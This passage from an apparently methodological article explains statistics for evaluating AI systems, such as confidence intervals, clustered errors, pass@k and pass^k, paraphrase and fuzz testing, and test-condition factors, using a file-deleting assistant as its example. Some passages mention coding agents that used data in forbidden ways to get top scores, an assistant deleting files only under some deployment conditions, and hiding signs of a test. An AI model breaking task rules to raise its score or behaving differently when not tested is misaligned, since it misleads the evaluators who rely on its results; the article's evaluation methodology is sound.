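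In Zhou and colleagues' results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the LeetCode problems. The 95% interval was 4.1 points wide for its score on those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for its score on similar problems in general. Pooling all 495 runs gave an interval 8.6 points wide. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for the tested problems and about half as wide as needed for similar ones.

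Keller and colleagues also propose a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which describes how scores arise instead of averaging them. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the odds of a correct answer. The method is called "mixed" because it estimates the abilities as fixed numbers but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The tester can use the spread of that curve to calculate how much the average score would change with other questions.

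They tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method also splits the variance into its two components. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, word problems about small tables, they were more consistent on each question but differed more from question to question. On the second, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, the reverse was true. So the first task is somewhat more like B and the second somewhat more like A.

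The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulty follows a bell curve. This suits questions that range gradually from easy to hard, but it poorly describes an assistant that is always safe on 98% of cases and always fails on the rest. An auditor looking for rare failures should therefore compare the result with a plain average before relying on it. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions.

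An auditor will usually want the generalized figure, because the client's users will have cases other than the auditor's 50. But the wider interval only applies to the population the cases came from. Zhou and colleagues used the newest public problems on the site and acknowledge that treating them as a random sample is an idealisation. The same is true of cases an auditor has invented.

### Cases that come in groups

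Testers often produce cases in batches. They write one folder structure and ask five questions about it, or take one template and change the names and numbers. These cases aren't independent, because if B fails on a template, it may fail on all of its variants.

Miller introduced clustered standard errors, a standard remedy from the social sciences, to the evaluation of language models. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the average. For every pair of cases in the same group, it multiplies their differences from the overall average. It then divides the sum of these products by the square of the total number of cases and adds the result to the variance. If cases in a group tend to be good or bad together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If all cases in a group always have the same result, the whole group counts as one observation.

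The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only a tenth.

When all groups are the same size, a simpler rule gives nearly the same answer. If each group contains *m* cases, and *ρ* is the share of the variance that comes from differences between groups, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the tester's 50 cases are ten templates with five variants each, and B always treats the variants of a template alike. Then *ρ* = 1, the variance is five times as large, and B's standard error rises from 2.0 to 4.4 points. That is what ten cases would have given. (Repeated runs of a case are also a group, with *m* = *K*, which is why pooling them as independent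 goes wrong.)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school mathematics problems affects the variability of scores. A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. About three quarters of the variance came from the templates, so extra variants of the same template added little information. Under the simple rule, the standard deviation should have grown by a factor of 2.8, but Qiu measured a factor of 3.5. The 100-template samples included a large share of the available templates, which made them more precise than the rule assumes.

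Groups don't always matter this much. Qiu also looked at SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects. For a typical agent, the project accounted for only about 3% of the variance. Still, 40 tasks taken from two projects were only as precise as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

Clustered errors also need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's, and checked how often they contained the true score. They did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, because a single group contains no information about how groups differ. Qiu therefore takes *ρ* from earlier results on similar cases and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. For average scores, this brought the share back to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well for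 the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where the share fell as low as 76%.

### Intervals for small numbers of runs

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers shouldn't use this interval with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

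The problem is much more serious when failures are rare. In 50 independent runs, A has a 36% chance of deleting nothing. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This is the main reason the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

Better intervals for a rate are easy to compute. The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact binomial interval, uses the probability of each possible count. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end is the success rate at which the chance of three or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. The Wilson interval uses a bell curve more carefully and never goes below 0% or above 100%.

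| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 1 of 50 | −2% to 6% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from the assumption that every rate is equally likely and update it with the results. For three of ten, this gives 11% to 61%. Ortin uses Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results. Clopper–Pearson intervals, however, contain the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, which is useful when an auditor has to defend a single result.

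All three alternatives still assume independent runs. If the data are grouped, an exact interval based on the pooled count will be too narrow, like any other interval based on that count. In the simulations with grouped data, even clustered standard errors failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width.

The first two rows of the table are real results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for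 a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later.

The success rate apparently doubled, but the intervals of 7% to 65% and 26% to 88% overlap a great deal. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, so it is better to compare the checkpoints directly. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur by chance 37% of the time. These counts are therefore weak evidence of an improvement. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, including 3 successes in 10 attempts on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

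Small changes in such counts deserve little attention. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI's May report, and in 2 of 10 according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarised an earlier AISI report. The exact interval for 2 of 10 is 3% to 56%.

These intervals describe only one case (*T* = 1 in the notation above), so the between-case variance can't be estimated, and even a thousand attempts would only measure the success rate on this network. AISI also notes that its networks lack active defenders. The calculation assumes that the tester decided on ten attempts in advance and didn't stop when the results suited them.

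AISI also counts the steps completed, which uses more of the information in each attempt. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. AISI's chart of these averages shades the area between the best and worst attempts. The shading shows the range of results, not a confidence interval. The range tends to widen as the tester adds attempts, while a confidence interval narrows.

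### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems takes more runs than measuring one, because the results of both vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 16*s*²/*d*² runs of each system, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites figures from Bjarnason and colleagues for agents on 500 programming tasks. Detecting a two-point difference there takes about nine complete passes, and a one-point difference about 36. The formula gives the same numbers when *s* is 1.5 points.

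Scores vary more between passes when a test has fewer tasks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) evaluated the same model twice on several benchmarks. Most scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, but on a benchmark with 50 tasks the gap was about 11. If the within-case variance is 0.1, the difference between two passes over 50 tasks has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1/50), or about 6 points, so random variation alone could explain a gap of 11.

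Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the program rates a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agents never saw. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations. When they compared three runs of one combination with three of another, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Ranking them reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

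A real improvement can be hard to see in single runs. A larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, a difference of seven standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. But if a team had tried each model once, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time.

When two systems face the same cases, the tester can compare them more precisely by subtracting their scores case by case. A hard case lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. Miller recommends this method because it needs no extra test runs. If the two systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. Zhou and colleagues used this method but still couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

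### Once, every time, and the same each time

A few runs may not be enough to rank two agents, but they can still help someone who can keep the best result. In the flight study, choosing the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. This gain assumes that attempts that broke the rules were removed first. Ten of the 312 runs had used data in forbidden ways, and they included the seven highest scores. A team that kept the highest score without checking for violations would quite likely have picked one of these runs whenever one was among its attempts.

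The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Its counterpart is pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. If a system succeeds on a case with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. Evaluators then average each measure over the cases.

Which measure matters depends on the consequences of a failed run. Pass@k is the relevant one for people who can safely try again, such as a programmer whose tests reject bad code or an attacker whom nobody is watching. The owner of a file assistant, however, needs every job to go well. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs will complete eight jobs in a row only 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time.

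Putting the observed success rate into the formulas gives biased estimates of these probabilities. Suppose the true rate is 50% and the tester does two runs. The true pass^2 is 25%. The observed rate will be 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so its square averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues use estimators that avoid this bias. If *c* of *m* runs succeed, they estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *m*. For pass@k, they calculate the same ratio using the *m* − *c* failures and subtract it from 1.

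With seven successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Of these, 35 contain only successes and 1 contains only failures. So pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99%. The method requires at least *k* runs of each case.

This estimator removes the bias but not the uncertainty. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives an estimated 92% chance of at least one success in five. That chance would be only 29% if the true success rate were at the bottom of its exact confidence interval, and more than 99% if it were at the top.

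The average success rate across a set of tasks doesn't determine pass@k or pass^k. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent that solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally difficult for it, the figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and hardly ever solved others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, allowing three attempts instead of one raised the pass rate by 15 to 19 percentage points.

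The measure of outcome consistency from the study by Rabanser and colleagues describes whether a system behaves the same way each time, which the previous two measures do not. It is (2*p* − 1)² averaged over cases. The chance that two runs of a case end the same way is (1 + (2*p* − 1)²)/2, so Assistant A's score of 0.92 means that two runs of the same case agree 96% of the time on average.

Here, too, the observed rate gives a biased answer. With a single run per case, the observed rate is always 0 or 1, so every system would look perfectly consistent. With two runs, a system that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.5 on average, although its true score is 0. Because (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the average over cases is 1 − 4*w*, where *w* is the within-case variance. The tester can correct the bias by using the estimate of *w* given earlier.

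The table applies the measures to four imaginary agents.

| Agent | One run | pass@8 | pass^8 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 90% of runs on every case | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of cases, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Succeeds in half of runs on every case | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The first two agents have the same average, but only the second is dependable over eight jobs, provided its owner doesn't give it the cases it can't handle. The third would look excellent to anyone who saw only its pass@8.

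Real systems come close to the last row. On the expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*, ByteDance's model Doubao scored 0.10 out of 1 in all three runs. In the LeetCode study, Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo had the lowest within-case variance, 0.011, which gives a consistency of 0.96, but it solved only 35% of the problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 87% with a consistency of 0.84, so a buyer who chose by consistency would have picked the much weaker model.

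## Randomising the inputs

Testers use the term "randomised testing" for four ways of choosing inputs by chance rather than habit, and the results support quite different claims. A tester with 500 runs available for a file assistant could draw 500 jobs at random from the records of real use. They could reword a few jobs many times each, or write a template with gaps for folder names and dates and let a program fill them in. They could also feed the assistant scrambled text and bizarre file names, a practice programmers call fuzzing.

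| Practice | What the tester randomises | What a result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Which real or expected jobs to run | How often the system fails in the population the jobs came from |
| Rewording | The wording or layout of a job | Whether the outcome depends on the wording |
| Templates | Names, numbers and other details in a fixed pattern | Whether the system can handle the pattern and not just one version of it |
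| Fuzzing | Characters, file names or folder structures, whether or not they make sense | That some input causes a failure |

Only a random sample of real jobs supports a claim about how often a behaviour occurs in use. If the assistant deletes files in 2% of ten thousand jobs generated from a template, that figure depends on which folder sizes and dates the template's author allowed, not on how often they occur in real users' jobs.

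### Drawing cases from use

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) recommends that developers build test sets that resemble what users ask. It also gives a formula for the number of cases needed, *z*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*ε*², where *m* is the expected score, *ε* is the acceptable error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an expected score of 80% and an error of 5 percentage points, this comes to 246 cases.

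An error of 5 points is far too large for measuring rare failures. At a failure rate of 2%, the formula gives a sample of only 31 cases, and an assistant with that rate would pass all 31 more than half the time. Reducing the error to 1 point raises the sample to 753 cases.

A tester who has drawn and run a good sample may want to forecast how the assistant will behave in use. The argument goes like this:

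1. The tester drew the cases at random from a definite population, such as every job that users gave the assistant in June.
2. The tester ran them under the conditions those users had, and graded the results correctly.
3. So the failure rate in the sample is close to the rate in June's jobs, within a margin the tester can calculate.
4. Future jobs will resemble June's in every respect that affects failure.
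5. So the assistant will fail about as often in future as it did in the sample.

Drawing at random from June's jobs can be difficult because privacy rules may withhold some of the records, possibly the ones with the most valuable files. Rudd and colleagues add that user feedback tends to be biased towards bad experiences, so a sample of complaints would exaggerate the failure rate. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes a similar problem in medicine. People usually have a brain scan for a reason, so a collection of scans may contain many more sick people than healthy ones. An error rate measured on those scans could be right for hospital patients but wrong for a programme that screens everybody.

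The assumption that future jobs will resemble June's is weaker still, because people change how they use a tool. If the assistant deletes files in 0.5% of summaries and 8% of clean-ups, and clean-ups grow from a fifth of jobs in June to half by December, the overall deletion rate will rise from 2% to 4.25%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A tester who recorded the type of each job can reweight the results whenever the mix changes.

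Reweighting doesn't help with jobs missing from the logs altogether. The logs contain nothing from customers who haven't signed up yet, or from people who tried the assistant once and gave up. If such jobs make up a share *q* of future use, and the measured rate *r* still holds for the rest, the overall rate can be anywhere from (1 − *q*)*r* to (1 − *q*)*r* + *q*. With *r* = 2% and *q* = 10%, that is 1.8% to 11.8%, and more runs of June's jobs would not narrow this range.

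These objections limit the claim but don't refute it. The sample still measures June's failure rate, which no other practice in the table can do, and the tester can draw a new one every few months. Rudd and colleagues recommend updating test sets regularly and comparing the scores with surveys of users. High scores alongside unhappy users suggest that the set isn't representative. Before launch, a product has no logs, so the tester has to sample from a guess about future use. The calculated margin then covers only random sampling error, not errors in the guess.

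### Judging an output when nobody knows the right answer

Random sampling soon produces jobs for which nobody has written down the correct result. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. Testers have two main ways around the problem.

A property-based test checks a rule that must hold for every input of some type. For the file assistant, one such rule is that summarising a folder must leave every file in it unchanged. A program can generate thousands of folders and check the rule after each run without judging the summary. In ordinary software, the testing tool also simplifies a failing input step by step until it finds the smallest one that still fails. This simplification is unreliable for assistant A, which deletes files at random, because a simplified folder will probably pass a single run even if it still contains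 the cause. The tester would have to run each version many times.

A metamorphic relation compares the outputs for related inputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication: if the inputs stand in a certain relation, the outputs must stand in another. In their example, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the relation was that a paraphrase should receive the same verdict. GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original and "entailment" to the paraphrase. At least one of these must be wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing which. (The original answer was correct. The text did not establish that the man it described was performing.)

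*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a typical metamorphic relation: replacing a word with its synonym should not change whether a model classifies a text as positive or negative. This rule is reliable only if the synonym is close in meaning to the original word. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three models, in 561,267 tests. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average. However, a manual check of 937 violations showed that roughly four in ten or more were false alarms, mostly because exact rules about language are hard to state.

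A relation that requires equal outputs can also miss serious faults. An assistant that wrongly deletes the same files under both wordings of a request satisfies it, and so does a model that gives every question the same bland reply. *SCORE* (2026), a method for evaluating answers about natural hazards, therefore checks that the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased and changes when the hazard or the place changes.

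Random variation causes violations too. If a model answers correctly in 95% of runs under both wordings, one run of each will disagree about 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Cho and colleagues report that this was not a major concern in their experiments. For an assistant that rarely fails, the relation is better stated in terms of rates, for example that renaming a folder should not change how often the assistant deletes files from it. The tester then needs many runs of each version.

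### When a neutral rewording changes the task

Suppose a tester rewords "Clean up the project folder" as "Clear the project folder", and the assistant deletes more files. "Clear" can mean "empty", so the assistant may just have followed the new instruction. The tester can't conclude from this result alone that the assistant is sensitive to wording.

Published tests contain similar mistakes. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers in several ways to see whether a model would still mark them correctly, and replacing words with synonyms worsened the marking most. In the cases it examined closely, the replacement could change the meaning or make the grammar inconsistent, so the model had some reason to reject the answer. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) asked people to compare 800 altered questions with the originals. They judged that 87% to 94% were equivalent in meaning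 and 91% to 99% still had the same answer, depending on the dataset.

A few rewordings that change the task can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. For example, a model might score 95% on every rewording that preserves the task. If 6% of the rewordings change the task, and the model's answers to those match the original answer key only 20% of the time, its score will fall to 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 20% = 90.5%. The tester will see a 4.5-point drop caused entirely by the faulty rewordings.

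In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took more care than most to keep paraphrases from changing the question. They had a model write several paraphrases of each question and threw out those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used a model to check whether both versions requested exactly the same information, and a program to test whether each version logically implied the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining mismatches could still cause an artificial drop of a few points, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

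### An effect of wording, or luck?

A tester comparing two wordings with the same meaning needs to know how much the results would differ by chance. Suppose they run a job 50 times with "Tidy up this folder" and 50 times with "Please put this folder in order". The assistant deletes files in 10 runs (20%) with the first wording and 14 (28%) with the second.

The 100 runs contain 24 failures. If the wording makes no difference, the failures should be split between the two groups as if the runs had been divided at random into two sets of 50. In 48% of such divisions, the split would be at least as uneven as 10 and 14, so chance could easily explain the difference.

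The result doesn't show that the wording is harmless, either. The difference of 8 points has a standard error of 8.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +25 points. The tester would need about 450 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

Testing more wordings with fewer runs of each makes chance differences look larger. If a tester runs each of ten wordings ten times, and the true failure rate is 24% for all of them, the observed rates will have a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76/10), or 13.5 points. The best and worst wordings will typically differ by about 40 points. A tester who reports only that gap will appear to have found a large effect of wording where none exists. To estimate the real variation, the tester can take the variance of the ten observed rates and subtract the part due to run-to-run noise, as with the between-case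 variance earlier.

If the tester only wants the average failure rate, it is better to give every run a new wording, as with cases, preferably one that a real user wrote.

Comparisons over many cases need to count changes for the better as well as for the worse. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaced the names or number formats in 677 pairs of mathematics problems, and recorded a "flip" whenever a model answered the original correctly and the new version incorrectly. This measure leaves out answers that went from wrong to right. Suppose 20 answers change, 12 for the worse and 8 for the better. Counting only the 12 makes the model look fragile, but 20 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. McNemar's test, which Rudd and colleagues suggest for paired yes-or-no ratings, is based on this comparison with coin tosses.

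### Comparing two collections of answers

Counting failures works when failure is easy to recognise. But a tester may also want to know whether rewording a prompt changes what a model writes, such as its medical advice, without having a rule for which answers are acceptable. Comparing one answer from each wording would not show this, because answers to the same prompt differ anyway. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a four-step test that compares whole distributions of answers.

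1. **Sampling.** The tester collects *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the altered one, say 20 of each.
2. **Similarity.** Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar pairs of answers are. One set of similarities comes from pairs of original answers (190 pairs when *k* is 20) and reflects ordinary variation. The other comes from pairing each original answer with each altered one (400 pairs).
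3. **Comparison.** The tester measures the gap between the two sets of similarities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they move apart. This number is the effect size.
4. **Shuffling.** The tester pools the 40 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 20, and calculates the gap again, repeating this perhaps 999 times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one)/(1 + the number of shuffles). If 29 of 999 shuffles qualify, it is 30/1,000, or 3%.

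The shuffling requires no new runs, which would be the expensive part. The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarities between them, because similarities that share an answer are correlated. It also assumes that all 40 answers are interchangeable if the change of wording has no effect. Running the two prompts on different days can break this assumption, but alternating them avoids the problem.

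A small p-value means that the answers have shifted in some way the similarity measure can detect, though not necessarily for the worse. A large p-value means only that the test found no such shift. Rare failures are particularly easy to miss, because the similarities hardly change if one answer in 50 turns dangerous. An agent may describe its work in the same words whether or not it has deleted anything, so the test should compare its actions as well as its messages.

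Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question, adding an instruction to act as a doctor, a comedian or one of six other characters. They expected the four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and the other four to alter them. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on the answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while two of the other roles had a significant effect for GPT-4 and three did for GPT-3.5. They conclude that smaller models did not follow this pattern, but their results for Llama-3.1-8B fit it as closely as their results for GPT-3.5 do.

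The experiment included 72 comparisons, each for one model and one role. Of these, 18 were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about four. To limit such false alarms, Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). Without this correction, a tester who tries 20 harmless rewordings has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

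Rauba and colleagues also asked models for advice on heart disease and altered the patient's details. Some changes, such as a new name, should make no difference to the advice, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should. Their poster reports that when they set the threshold so that the test flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes, it flagged between 2% and 23% of the relevant ones, depending on the model. Either the models mostly ignored important medical details or the test failed to detect changes in their answers. Either way, an auditor who found no significant shift would have learned little. Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and call for stronger evidence.

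### How sensitive recent models are

Early studies reported that accuracy depended heavily on how a prompt was formatted. Faghih and colleagues cite one in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options, or searched its reply for a fixed pattern, instead of grading a freely written answer. An unexpected format could therefore cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

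To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions in 12 formats and used a language model to judge whether each reply matched the right answer. Under the old scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the new scoring, the standard deviation was about half a point. A carefully written program that checked mathematical answers gave similarly stable results, so the grading has to be accurate but doesn't have to involve a language model.

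The averages were stable, but the answers to individual questions varied more. When people graded a sample of replies by hand, only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions received the same verdict in all 12 formats, compared with 86% for ARC-Challenge. Gains on some questions had evidently offset losses on others.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with their paraphrases. Across 13 models and four sets of questions, average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. Yet a model's usual verdict over all versions of a question differed from its verdict on the original wording for up to 23% of questions. That maximum comes from very small models; for GPT-4.1, the share was 3% on school mathematics and 14% on obscure facts. Some of the changes on factual questions also matter less than they appear to. One small model changed its verdict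 on 22% of the obscure questions but answered only about 1% of them correctly, so it must mostly have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

Some of these changes may not be due to the specific wording, even though both studies used settings meant to exclude random sampling. When two tokens are nearly tied, any rewording can change which one the model picks, just as rounding can. On such questions the model would also give mixed answers to a single wording at a normal temperature, so repeated runs would reveal the same uncertainty as rewording. Neither study compares the two methods.

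Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) state this limit in *Brittlebench*. They split the variation in correct answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variation in most of the freely available models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Because they ran each version only once, they call these figures upper bounds on the effect of wording wherever the model's output is random. Their versions also included typing errors and stray symbols, so the figures don't measure paraphrasing alone.

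Paraphrasing had a small effect on most of their models. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst of three types of paraphrase lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. They suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy for other models, because such paraphrases standardise the language. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested systems that look up documents before answering, and found that rewrites by people lowered accuracy substantially. It ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the differences between repeats were small compared with the drop, which rules out luck as the main explanation, at least for averages.

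Rewording matters more when models have similar scores. In Romanou and colleagues' study, a single alteration changed the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. According to Faghih and colleagues, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered scores but largely preserved rankings. The two results are compatible if most of the ranking changes were swaps between adjacent models, which can also happen by chance.

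### Generating cases from a template

A template fixes the structure of a task and leaves the details open. For the file assistant, it might be "Delete every file in [folder] older than [number] days, except [list]". The author adds constraints, for example that the listed files must exist. A program then fills the gaps and works out which files should remain, so every new case comes with its right answer.

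The best-known example of randomised inputs is GSM-Symbolic, which *LPDS* (2026) describes as 100 templates made from school mathematics problems. Each template contains variables, constraints and a step-by-step solution. If a model has memorised the original problems, its score should fall when the names and numbers change.

The evidence for such falls is mixed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a statistically significant effect in 40% of the models. One small model's accuracy dropped from 19% on the original problems to 12% on the variants. That drop would be significant on its own (p = 0.03), but not after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.44). *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the problems' content more deeply and reported a consistent decline in accuracy. But deeper changes may also make a problem harder, so a decline doesn't prove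 memorisation.

The scoring rule can also lower scores. *VAR-MATH* (2025) tests several variants of each competition problem, and its strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every variant right. As with pass^k, a model with a 90% chance of getting each of five independent variants right has only a 59% chance of getting all five right, even if it has memorised nothing. *VAR-MATH* therefore also reports a loose score with partial credit, which helps to distinguish memorisation from instability, and it attributes the falls in score to both.

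Extra versions of a template add less information than new templates, as Qiu's results on school mathematics showed. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), with 20 versions of each of 100 templates, 93% of the remaining variance came from differences between templates. The 2,000 problems measured accuracy about as precisely as 213 original problems would have.

### Fuzzing

In ordinary software, fuzzing means feeding a program random or damaged input to see whether it crashes. A language model accepts almost any text without crashing, so the tester needs another sign of failure, such as a missing file, which a property-based test can check for. When testing a file assistant, varying the folder is often more useful than scrambling the instruction. The fuzzer can add empty files, very long names, names with line breaks, and links that lead elsewhere. A fuzzer could have generated the Windows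 junctions that led a coding agent to delete the wrong files.

Damaging the text of a question can lower a model's accuracy. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering test questions, turned "Which describes only a physical change?" into "Whach deescribes oonly a physical change?", and the model under test switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In Romanou and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful type of damage to words or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, more than paraphrasing did for either model. Accuracy in two other models fell fairly steadily as the number of typing errors grew. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss across three of the most harmful alterations only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

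The percentage of fuzzed inputs that cause a failure depends on how the fuzzer makes them, so it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use. Finding no failures is also weak evidence that there are none, since random changes cover very little of the range of possible inputs. If assistant D deletes files only when it reads one particular sequence of five words, and the fuzzer picks five words at random from a list of 10,000, each attempt has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding that sequence. To find it, a tester has to use the assistant's earlier responses to choose the next attempt, which is adversarial probing rather than fuzzing.

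## Varying the conditions of the test

Assistant C always deletes files under a condition that holds in 2% of deployments, and never deletes them otherwise. If a tester's set-up lacks that condition, varying the inputs won't expose this behaviour.

A factor is anything experimenters vary, and its levels are the values it can take. The table lists some factors for a file assistant. The hidden date and server load described in earlier sections are also factors.

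| Factor | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Tools | One tool for viewing and editing files, or two separate ones |
| Faults | None, time-outs, cut-off results |
| Permissions | Asks before every deletion, asks once, never asks |
| System prompt | Short, detailed, detailed with a warning about deletions |
| Memory | The whole history, a summary, only the last few steps |
| Time limit | None, an hour, ten minutes |
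| Computing resources | The recommended amount, three times as much, no limit |
| Network | None, simulated, live |
| Signs of a test | Obvious, or removed as far as possible |

### Nine set-ups in place of 81

A full factorial design runs every combination of factor levels, so the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Four factors with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and ten such factors give 59,049.

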